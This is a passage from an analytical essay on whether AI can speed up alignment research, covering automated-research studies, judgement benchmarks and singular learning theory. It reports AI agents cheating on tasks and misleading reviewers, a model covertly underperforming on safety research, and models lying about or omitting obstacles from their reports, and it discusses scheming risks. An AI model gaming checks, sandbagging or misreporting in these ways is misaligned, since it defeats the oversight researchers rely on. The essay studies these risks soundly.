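People still make the decisions in steps 1 and 5, because models don't yet have good enough judgement. The founders want to put people with good research judgement in charge of many AI researchers, much as universities give successful professors larger labs. They also want to record these people's decisions so that models can learn from them. They expect people and models to start by building one large body of work together, as programmers do with coding agents, rather than leaving models alone with a list of problems. Much of the preparation is mundane, such as building a tool that lets a model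 check its work against a model from another family, which should be less likely to make the same mistakes.

### Twenty years of progress in two

Daniel Murfet's aim is to make twenty years' progress in two. If AI makes all of the work ten times as fast, that is exactly what happens. If some of the work stays at human speed, the total is:

time = (human share × 20 years) + (AI share × 20 years ÷ speed-up)

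With a quarter of the work at human speed and a tenfold speed-up for the rest, this comes to:

(0.25 × 20) + (0.75 × 20 ÷ 10) = 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 years

The total of six and a half years is more than twice Irving's three-year timeline, and it leaves out the time needed to turn the results into a method and persuade a company to use it. Faster AI would help little, because doubling its speed would save only nine months, and even infinitely fast AI would leave the five years of human work. Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law.

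Theory would help most by shrinking the human share. If better filters cut it from 25% to 5%, the total would fall to 2.9 years with the same tenfold speed-up:

(0.05 × 20) + (0.95 × 20 ÷ 10) = 1 + 1.9 = 2.9 years

AI would then have to do its part 19 times as fast as people to reach Murfet's two years. Nobody has measured the human share, and it probably differs a lot between projects. People can also work at the same time as the AI, and an organisation can hire more of them, but neither helps when each decision depends on the one before. For example, someone has to settle on a definition before it makes sense to prove theorems about it.

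### What AI can already do

AI has become very good at the proving step. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. OpenAI also published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers in the announcement.

Resolution's founders cite an earlier result about points in a plane as a dramatic example of this progress. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Mathematicians had tried for decades to prove this before AI disproved it.

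This is encouraging for work on debate, which also depends on proofs. But Erdős had stated the problem precisely, and mathematicians agreed on what would count as a solution. A theorist working on debate may have to find the right problem first, and as long as people have to do that, AI can't do all of the research.

The best evidence from alignment research itself is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study of ten measurable failures. The researchers gave teams of five AI agents one failure at a time, such as sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent read about earlier work, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers hid another benchmark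 from the agents, disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and had a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, inspect the agents' code.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

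In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That model then scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the same ten failures, but the trial is a small example of the bootstrapping that Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on.

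None of this required any theory. The agents used benchmarks to find out which ideas worked, so Resolution's argument adds little for failures that people can already measure well. The study does support the founders' belief in having several filters, because when agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others. The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing.

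The agents' ideas were also less varied than the number of attempts suggests. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach from the published literature. A person who saw hundreds of attempts agree might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Some failures may also appear only after a model has worked for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. Theorists hope to help by predicting such failures before any model shows them.

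### Whether AI can choose what is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for empirical safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and saw a clear difference. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

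Random guessing would score 50%, give or take about five points, so even the best score is only about two standard deviations above chance. Almost all the other models were closer to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A model can evidently be very good at carrying out assigned tasks and still be poor at predicting which safety projects experts will think worthwhile.

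The test has weaknesses. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* argued that neither the people nor the models could form a considered opinion, because people had about ten minutes per proposal and the models had little room to think and no web search. Before the discussions and the filtering, people's estimated agreement with each other was only 53%. Claude Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on proposals that addressed different questions. Nobody carried out the research to see which proposal turned out better, so the experts could be wrong.

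*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with papers people published in 2026. The models took up many of the same topics and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete plans that people pursued. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI judged the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in chance of success. AI ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models were not simply finding opportunities that people had missed.

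Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people at judging proposals. Models may also choose better when they can see results. The agents in Chen's study saw how each attempt scored, and their scores rose steadily.

Theorists can rarely give AI such quick feedback. It may take years to learn whether a definition was a good choice, and neither test of judgement included choosing definitions. Until somebody directly tests how well AI does this, it seems safest to assume that people will have to keep choosing the definitions, which limits how much of the work AI can take over.

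### How honest AI researchers could still mislead people

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the most detailed case against relying on automated research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this research could go catastrophically wrong even if the AI isn't scheming (covertly pursuing an aim of its own).

In one form of bootstrapping, people and the current AI study the next model and combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely that model is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the model, and it helps assess its own successor. An error in any generation could put a dangerous AI in charge of the research that was supposed to detect danger.

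The argument starts from tasks that people judge badly, such as working out what a set of experiments implies about a future AI. This task has no clear rules. People can do some tasks of that kind reliably, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like. But their judgements about what experiments imply can be wrong in a consistent direction. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. In alignment, the correction could come too late, because a developer who trusts a mistaken assessment may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

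Researchers also can't put a very capable model in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they study proxies, such as its answers on honesty tests, signals in its internal activity, or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to decide how much they can infer about the real model from a good result on a proxy. People judge this badly, and an AI that learned from their judgements would too.

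Even if every paper is correct, people can go wrong when they combine them, as in the example of ten papers that share one account of how models behave. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% chance that the next model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. If there is a 20% chance that the shared account is wrong and the papers are worthless, the risk is about 10%, roughly a hundred times higher:

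(0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 0.1%) ≈ 10%

All of this could happen in research by people. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors would be harder to find in research by AI:

1. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive are mostly ones people don't notice.
2. AI makes mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers don't look for them. It might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so tell the model under test that it is taking a test.
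3. Copies of a model make more similar mistakes than different people do.
4. AI can produce so much research that nobody can trace all the ways in which the results depend on one another.
5. A solution for superintelligence may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Today's models already make the more obvious errors. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such a task in 29% of cases. The testers could spot this easily because they knew the tasks were impossible. *IdeaTaste*'s findings also fit the first reason on the list, since the AI proposals came closest to human work in the quality that is easiest to see.

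The paper shows how a careful team could end up confident and wrong, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is. The fourth and fifth reasons also depend on how people organise the work. A team that refuses to rely on anything it can't understand will avoid the fifth problem, but will progress more slowly than a less strict rival.

### Why two of the authors are automating research anyway

Irving and Pfau, two of the paper's four authors, later helped found Resolution, which relies heavily on automation. Its founders cite the paper in their launch post and accept that automation could fail even with honest AI and help from theory. They plan to study how it could fail while they try to make it work. They also think a large organisation is a good place to do this, because researchers in one area may notice an obstacle that others have missed.

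Bowkis and colleagues also see two ways to get AI to do these difficult tasks well, and both need theory of the kind Resolution wants to do. The first is to train AI on similar tasks that people can judge, and rely on it to do equally well on the ones they can't. To trust this, developers would need to predict how training generalises, and the paper lists learning theory as one way to do so. The second is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones.

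Existing oversight methods aren't ready to check AI-assisted alignment research. Debate was designed for arguments in which each step follows from the last, so a judge can refute the whole argument by finding one bad step. A safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another, and no existing method combines such evidence satisfactorily. Resolution would therefore be using automated research to develop the theory that would make automated research trustworthy. This may still work, since people can start with results they are able to check, but the theory won't be available at the beginning, when Resolution's founders need it to speed up the research.

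Theory could make it easier to combine evidence into an assessment by reducing how many pieces of evidence are needed, which would leave people fewer connections between them to understand. A single theorem might replace hundreds of experiments, though the whole assessment would then depend on whether the theorem's assumptions were true.

### Which parts of theory people can check

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research distinguishes three kinds of research by how easily people can check them, which helps identify the parts of theory that AI could safely speed up. Research is easiest to check when the goal is to improve a number, as it was for the agents in Chen's study. Ordinary science is harder to check because people have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with new experiments. Conceptual research is the hardest because people can only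 think and argue, as in philosophy. Carlsmith thinks people have judged ordinary science well and conceptual research poorly.

By this standard, theory doesn't automatically count as conceptual. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith puts it with empirical science. He also counts formal proof as a strong form of checking. Most kinds of theoretical alignment work mix parts that people can check with parts they can't:

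| Kind of theory | What people or computers can check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| SLT and computational mechanics | Predictions about networks that people can train today | Whether the same account will hold for far more capable networks |
| Heuristic arguments | Estimates for failures common enough to count | Estimates for failures too rare to count |
| Theory of debate | Proofs, and some assumptions about training | Whether the training of an ASI will meet the assumptions |
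| Agent foundations | Proofs | Whether the definitions describe the agents people worry about |

Suppose an AI proves that if training meets condition A, the chance of unsafe behaviour is below one in a million. Lean can check the proof, but not whether a real model's training meets condition A, which is an empirical question. If engineers are 90% sure that it does, the theorem supports at most about 90% confidence in the model's safety, and a more rigorous proof won't raise that figure.

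The theorem may still have been worth proving. It lets engineers ask whether training meets condition A instead of whether a model will be safe in situations nobody has seen. If they can measure A during training, they have a much better test than before. But if A is something like "the model always finds the best available strategy", they still have a question they can't answer. Theorists can therefore make automated research more reliable by choosing assumptions that people can measure. Otherwise, even an elegant theorem may do little except increase people's confidence.

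Carlsmith draws a different lesson from the same distinction. He would automate empirical research first and use it to improve how people supervise AI, including on conceptual questions. He is cautiously optimistic that this could produce an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts without any major conceptual advance that people can't test. He expects such advances to matter for superintelligence itself. On that view, a theorist whose work makes no testable predictions might do better to wait until AI can help people judge it, while SLT and computational mechanics belong with the research to automate first.

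### Would AI that can do this research be safe to use?

Jeremy Gillen, of Resolution's agent foundations team, once believed that people could build superhuman research assistants out of language models without much danger, because the models only imitated text and had no goals of their own. He changed his mind because he thinks research requires goals. Researchers constantly meet unexpected obstacles, and can get past them only by choosing actions for the results they will bring. Gillen therefore expects AI to acquire imprecisely specified goals at about the time it becomes general enough to do research.

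Gillen sees two likely outcomes. Developers might get something like a small civilisation of AI researchers with their own aims, whom people would have to persuade to work on alignment. Or they might get systems that complete well-defined tasks but can't direct research. The second is safer, but people who can lead research would then be the bottleneck, so he expects only a moderate speed-up. In terms of Murfet's aim, the human share of the work would stay high.

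One reader replied that a system can be capable of pursuing goals without pursuing the same goal everywhere. For example, it might work hard on a proof when asked and have no goals the rest of the time. Gillen accepted the distinction but thought such a system would be unstable, because competent research needs some long-term goals, and these give the system a reason to make its goals consistent. Carlsmith considers a stronger version of the worry, that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. He notes that this view implies strong predictions about how little science people will get from AI that isn't scheming.

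The results of 2026 are some evidence against that stronger version. Gillen made his argument when Claude 3.5 was among the best models, and AI has since disproved a decades-old conjecture without any sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. This is weaker evidence against Gillen's own view, because he expected safer systems to manage well-defined tasks, and settling a conjecture that people have already stated is that sort of task. One worrying sign is that, according to an OpenAI report quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model did weaker work on some safety research without saying so.

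Mathematical proofs can be checked formally, unlike most alignment research. A proof that passes Lean is valid even if a scheming AI wrote it, though people still have to make sure that it proves the right statement. An essay on which definition of an agent to adopt can't be checked this way. Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting useful work from a scheming AI when people can check the work formally or by experiment, but he regards using such an AI at all as dangerous and a last resort.

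But an AI that people can't trust could still choose which true theorems to prove, and fail to mention that an assumption is false. It could do this without scheming. OpenAI says in its November 2026 safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

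## Can foundational research produce usable tools before they are needed?

Engineers can sometimes use part of a theory long before anyone finishes it. Timaeus is the best test of whether this can happen in time for alignment, because it started from mature mathematics, has had three years to work, and published goals with target dates.

### How steam boilers became safer

In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland argued for foundational research by comparing AI safety to the history of steam engines. Engineers in the early 1800s improved the engines by trial and error. Higher pressure made them more efficient but also made boilers explode. After an explosion at Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a committee of the British Parliament recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Hoogland compares the valves to the guardrails on today's AI models and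 the pressure tests to evaluations for dangerous abilities. In Hoogland's account, a deeper understanding came only with thermodynamics, two to five decades later, and AI safety now needs a similar advance.

In a 2021 essay in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, computer scientist Nancy Leveson used the same history to argue for better foundations in software engineering. She supports part of Hoogland's account. Safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated, did not stop the number of explosions from rising, partly because engineers didn't understand what happened inside a boiler. But she also gives a reason unrelated to physics, which is that operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

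The accident records also point to ordinary causes. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, listed 1,046 explosions that had killed 4,076 people by 1866. He could suggest a cause for 649 of them, though he thought many of the suggestions were wrong. Wear and corrosion accounted for 145, and excess pressure for 137, often because someone had wedged or overloaded a safety valve. Another 244 came from faulty construction or weak internal tubes. An inspector could have found many of these faults without knowing any thermodynamics.

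Science helped, but the most useful research was narrower than a theory of heat. Between 1831 and 1836, the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study why boilers exploded, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that many people believed water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. The experiments disproved this. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and the findings didn't spread widely until the government issued a summary in 1849, 13 years after the study ended.

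Langlois and colleagues estimate that steamboats on America's western rivers had about one explosion per 13 million person-miles in 1825 and one per 179 million in 1851. Traffic grew so fast that the yearly number of explosions still rose, from about 4 to 10. Much of the drop in the rate came from craftsmen who gradually made better pumps, gauges and boilers. In 1852 Congress required yearly inspections with a pressure test, and the average rate over the next five years was about 70% lower than over the previous five. A writer in Scientific American credited the law. Langlois and colleagues suspect that government research may have done more than regulation overall, but their paper is a first draft and they don't clearly separate the effects of the two.

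Theory without enforcement was not enough to make boilers safe. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States, although engineers in both countries had the same physics. *Learning from Ignorance* (Safety in Engineering, 2022) describes progress on pressure vessels as "largely empirical" for many decades.

This history gives Hoogland's argument less support than the talk suggests. Boilers became safer through small improvements, experiments aimed at a specific failure, and inspection. Thousands of people died before engineers learned what went wrong, and AI researchers may not get to learn from a series of failed superintelligences. That is a good reason to want a theory in advance, but steam engineers never had one in advance, so their success doesn't show that developing one that early is possible.

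### What singular learning theory measures

Two networks can have the same training loss and still behave differently on new data. Singular learning theory (SLT) provides a second quantity to measure, which depends on how many nearby parameter settings work almost as well.

Take a trained network and let its loss rise by a small tolerance ε. The parameter settings that stay within this tolerance fill some volume V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, roughly as a power of ε:

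V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The power λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted from Watanabe's earlier work. (The full formula can also contain a logarithm of ε.) Two networks with a single parameter *w* show how it works:

- If the loss is *w*², it stays below ε when *w* lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
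- If the loss is *w*⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

With a tolerance of 0.0001, the interval is 0.02 long in the first network and 0.2 long in the second, so *w* can change more in the second network without raising the loss much. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

Parameters can also cancel each other out. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The network has two parameters, but λ is only 1/2. In a classical statistical model, where the data determine each of *d* parameters separately, λ is *d*/2. Neural networks have many parameters that do nothing or cancel out, so their λ can be much lower than *d*/2, which makes λ a better guide to a network's complexity than the number of parameters.

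Complexity matters because it affects which solution a learner should prefer. For a region around a good setting *w*\*, SLT gives a quantity called the free energy:

F ≈ *n*L(*w*\*) + λ log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples and L(*w*\*) is the average loss. An ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting by how well it explains the data, puts most of its weight on the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50:

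| Training examples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,100 + 92 = 1,192 | 1,000 + 461 = 1,461 |
| 100,000 | 11,000 + 115 = 11,115 | 10,000 + 576 = 10,576 |

The learner starts with the simple solution and switches to the complex one at about 43,000 examples. SLT researchers call such a switch a phase transition. A developer would want to know about it because the model may have started to solve its task in a new way while its loss barely changed.

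Timaeus and its collaborators found a real case in small transformers that they trained on regression problems. The transformers memorised the answers when the training data had few kinds of problem, and learned a general method when it had many. For numbers in between, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorising. The free-energy formula explains this well. Memorisation gave a lower loss, but its complexity, measured by λ, rose with the number of kinds of problem until the lower loss no longer made up for it.

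Singular learning theory (SLT) describes Bayesian learning, but developers train neural networks by gradient descent. Hoogland acknowledges this gap and treats SLT's results as predictions that researchers have to test on ordinary networks.

### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead make many small random changes to the parameters and see how much the loss goes up. Their estimate is:

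λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss at the sampled settings − loss at *w*\*), where β = 1/log *n*

They draw each setting *w* with a probability proportional to:

exp(−*n*βL(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²)

The first term favours settings with a low loss. The second keeps the samples close to the trained network, and a larger γ keeps them closer. In practice, a program repeatedly takes a gradient descent step on a small batch of data and adds a pull back towards *w*\* and some random noise.

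The two one-parameter networks show why this works. If the pull is weak, the average loss of the samples is 1/(2*n*β) when the loss is *w*², and 1/(4*n*β) when it is *w*⁴. Multiplying by *n*β gives 1/2 and 1/4, the correct values of λ. For a larger network with a million training examples, *n*β is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss would mean λ is about 72.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the method on deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A mathematician had recently derived the exact learning coefficient for such networks, so they could check their estimates against it. They generated many networks with random shapes and up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely matched the exact values across several orders of magnitude.

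This was a good test of the sampling, but deep linear networks are much simpler than language models, because they can only compute what a single matrix could, however many layers they have. The exact values were also for the simplest of the best solutions, whereas Furman and Lau sampled around one chosen at random, so the exact and sampled values did not have to agree perfectly. In a second test, they used a small, ordinary nonlinear network, for which no exact answer exists. The new sampler agreed with a slower, established one for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

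Lau and colleagues also found that λ could distinguish networks with similar training loss. They trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most versions ended with a training loss near zero, but those trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had a lower estimated λ and made fewer mistakes on new images.

### From toy models to small transformers

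Timaeus's first plan was to watch λ during training to detect when a model acquired a new ability. The plan depended on phase transitions being common. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it said the lack of evidence for this was the strongest criticism it knew of.

A reader of the launch announcement asked whether anyone had established a phase transition in a network that wasn't a toy. Many networks show a sudden drop in loss, but a network that has to learn several parts of a skill together can produce the same curve without a phase transition in the physicist's sense. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a rapid change in a network during training from a Bayesian learner's switch from preferring one solution to preferring another as data accumulate. Measuring λ before and after a change gives evidence of a Bayesian switch, since the later solution should be more complex.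 The researcher conceded that nobody had yet established a Bayesian switch outside toy networks, but was reasonably confident that such switches existed.

Timaeus reported its first results about four months after the launch. In a toy model, λ detected the transitions that theorists had worked out by hand. Timaeus then looked at a language transformer with 3 million parameters and a regression transformer with 50,000, and found that both learned in distinct stages. Some of the boundaries between stages showed up in λ but not in the loss. In the language model, the stages matched patterns in the text, such as common pairs of words and, later, sequences that had appeared earlier in the same passage.

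These results resolved part of the reader's doubt. The changes were consistent with Bayesian transitions but not necessarily fast, so Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages". It now expected that enough of a model's important structure would form in stages to make the approach worthwhile, but that some would not. An alarm based on λ could therefore miss a dangerous ability that developed in some other way.

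### Larger models, and an independent check

In early 2024, Timaeus hoped to apply its tools to GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters, by the end of the year. By early 2025 it had scaled them to models with several billion parameters. A few hundred samples were often enough for consistent estimates, though Timaeus had worried that larger models would need far more. The sampler uses more memory than training, but standard methods for splitting a model across many chips kept this manageable.

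Consistent estimates can still be wrong, and large language models have no exact values to check them against. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) looked for another standard of comparison in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, matches opening and closing brackets.

They first worked out, without using SLT, which of the model's 144 components did this job. They switched components off, or removed particular information from their outputs, and watched how the model's answers changed. Removing the information about which brackets were still open cut its accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing random information of the same size made little difference. They assigned roles to 26 components in this way.

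They then measured the geometry of all the components at 154 points in training and compared the results. At the end of training, ranking the components by a careful estimate of λ gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of switching them off, with a correlation of 0.64. This is encouraging for SLT because the two measurements are very different. But on brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

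Ji and colleagues also found a serious problem with the standard sampler. It was supposed to stay near the trained model, but it changed each weight by several times its typical size and altered the model's predictions. When they made the pull toward the trained model strong enough to prevent this, the result depended almost entirely on that pull rather than on the model. They had to build a different sampler that rejected any weights outside a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

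Inside that region, almost all of the estimate came from ordinary curvature, where loss grows as *w*². At one typical setting, the correction for steeper or flatter shapes was about 0.03% of the total. Researchers could already measure curvature without SLT, so the theory added little there. However, the faulty sampler's estimates rose and fell with the model's ability to tell how far back the matching bracket was, which the careful measurements missed. The sampler may therefore be useful even though it doesn't measure λ.

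This result covers one task in one model, and Timaeus's results on small transformers may not have the same problem. But the fault concerns the basic instrument, and it came to light in November 2026, nearly two years after Timaeus reported eliminating its main worries about scaling. Anyone using λ to decide whether a model is safe would need to know what the sampler is measuring.

### Susceptibilities and "spectroscopy"

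A single number for the complexity of a whole network gives little information about what the network has learned. In April 2025, Timaeus introduced a finer measurement called a susceptibility. It estimates how one component of a model would respond if a particular piece of text became slightly more common in the training data.

Nobody has to retrain the model to find out. Researchers draw many slightly altered versions of it, as they do when estimating λ. For each version they record how much the changes to one component raise the overall loss, and how well the model predicts a particular word in a particular context. The susceptibility is:

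χ = −Cov[φ(*w*), ℓ(*w*) − L(*w*)]

Here φ(*w*) is the measurement for the component, ℓ(*w*) is the loss on the chosen word, and L(*w*) is the average loss on all words. Cov is the covariance, which is large when two quantities rise and fall together. Each word has one susceptibility per component, and together these form a profile of how the model handles that word.

In a transformer with 3 million parameters, these profiles separated the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence from the other heads. (Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.) Researchers already knew which heads these were, so the result was a test of the method.

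*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a richer model, Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. The title refers to how chemists infer a substance's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs. The researchers took 60,000 words in context from each of 13 collections of text, including computer code, court documents and scientific papers. They computed a profile for each of the 780,000 examples and used an algorithm to look for groups of similar profiles.

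It found 510 groups, and most of those the researchers checked had a clear theme. The model handled asterisks used for multiplication differently from asterisks used for emphasis. It also treated words with the same function alike, so "will", "must", "should" and "would" were grouped together when they followed a subject.

Gordon and colleagues compared the groups with the output of sparse autoencoders, the interpretability tools that had disappointed Google DeepMind's team. About half of the groups, 259 of 510, matched a component that sparse autoencoders had found in a somewhat larger model. Agreement between two very different methods is evidence that both detect something real, but not that either is useful for safety.

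The groups also held together when the researchers recomputed the profiles in larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched those models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 groups. A larger model should have learned more patterns, so the method was probably missing many of them. Most of the patterns it found involved grammar, punctuation and formatting. Nobody has yet used the method to find something like a tendency to deceive, and Gordon and colleagues say it has not been demonstrated at frontier scale.

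### What Timaeus planned for 2025 and what appeared

Timaeus's review of 2024 set goals for several time horizons, and most of them can now be compared with published work:

| Goal | Planned for | What had appeared by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell memorisation from real ability in tests of AI models | April 2025 | Ji and colleagues mention no such test in their overview of SLT research |
| Find the limits of compression, to assess the risk of weight theft | April 2025 | A paper on compression in October 2025, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters |
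| Work with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters | During 2025 | Ji and colleagues list uses on models of up to 9 billion |
| Find the parts of a network that do a given task | During 2025 | Susceptibilities in April 2025, and 510 groups of words in January 2026 |
| Develop new alignment methods | 2027 or later | A method called patterning in January 2026, and a trial on a 9-billion-parameter model in September |

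The memorisation test would have been the most immediately useful, because a model that has seen the answers to a safety test can pass it without being safe. In the regression experiment, λ differed between a transformer that had memorised its problems and one that had learned a general method, which suggests how the test might work. But the researchers knew both solutions in advance, whereas a tester with one large model and one estimate of λ has no known solutions to compare it with. Timaeus may also have finished the project with the UK AI Security Institute without publishing it.

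The compression project matters for security because thieves can steal a smaller file faster. If a thief can copy out 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed, stealing a 1,000-gigabyte model takes 100 days. If the thief can first compress the model to a quarter of its size without ruining it, that falls to 25 days. A developer who knew the limit of compression could work out how much outgoing traffic is safe to allow. The paper came about six months late. It related λ to how far a model can be compressed, which is a step towards such a limit, although a security team could also try the best compression methods it knows.

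Timaeus missed its target for scale, at least in public. It had expected to reach models with tens of billions of parameters in 2025, but the largest published use a year later was on a model with 9 billion. Its alignment methods arrived ahead of schedule.

Patterning runs the logic of susceptibilities in reverse. If researchers know how each part of a model responds to each kind of data, they can look for the change in data that would produce the response they want. Suppose that 1% more of data type *c* strengthens an unwanted habit by 2 units and a useful skill by 1, while 1% more of type *f* strengthens the habit by 1 unit and the skill by 3. To weaken the habit by 1 unit and leave the skill alone, the developer has to solve:

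2*c* + *f* = −1

*c* + 3*f* = 0

The answer is to use 0.6% less of *c* and 0.2% more of *f*. The equations in a real model involve many kinds of data and components, but the principle is the same.

This would be an advance on current practice, in which developers mostly choose data by trial and error. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Murfet applied the idea to reduce biases in a reward model. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, so a bias in the scores can become a bias in the finished model. This is the closest that Timaeus's research has come to a usable alignment tool. Its value to a developer depends on whether it works better than simpler ways of cleaning up the same data.

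Patterning also has a mathematical limit, because a susceptibility describes only the response to a small change in data. Theorists worry most about large changes, such as a model that behaves well under supervision and badly once it has real power. Hoogland hopes that more terms in the same expansion might cover larger changes, as they often do in physics.

### Simplex predicted a shape and then found it

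Simplex's best-known result is a clearer success for theory than anything Timaeus has produced, though on a smaller scale. It began with a prediction from computational mechanics about how a transformer should organise its internal activity.

Suppose a machine has two hidden states and prints a symbol at each step. In state A it prints "1" 90% of the time, and in state B 50% of the time. Someone who thinks the two states are equally likely and then sees a "1" should raise the probability of A to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%. The probabilities change again with each new symbol, because the symbol is evidence about the state and the machine may move to another state. To predict the symbols as well as possible, an observer must track these probabilities, which researchers call a belief state.

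When a machine has three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. For some machines, the points for all possible histories form a fractal. In 2024, Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the symbols from a machine of this kind, without ever showing it the hidden states. The theory predicted that the fractal would appear in the transformer's internal activity, and they found it there using a linear map from that activity to the triangle. The shape became clearer as training went on.

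The researchers also tried a machine for which different belief states can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer still represented these states differently, although the researchers had to combine the activity of several layers to see the difference. Though trained only to predict the next symbol, the model had also learned about the more distant future. For safety research, this suggests that a model's internal activity can contain more information about its predictions than its next output reveals.

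The same test is hard to carry out on a large language model, because nobody knows what hidden process generates human writing, so researchers can't work out what shape to look for. The number of hidden states is also a problem. Ten independent machines with three states each have 59,049 joint states, so a joint belief about them takes 59,048 numbers, while ten separate beliefs take only 20 in total. In 2026, Shai, Riechers and colleagues reported that transformers learn separate beliefs when the parts of a process are independent, which makes the theory more plausible for large models. But the clearest demonstrations still come from small transformers and artificial data, so Simplex has a well-confirmed theory but no tool that a frontier developer could use yet.

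### Whether this is fast enough

Resolution's founders wrote in June 2026 that no theory nonprofit had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale, and the record fits their claim. *Patterning in Practice* came out three months later, but its trial on a 9-billion-parameter reward model doesn't change that conclusion. The conclusion would change only if a leading company chose its training data differently, or held back a model, because of something theorists had measured.

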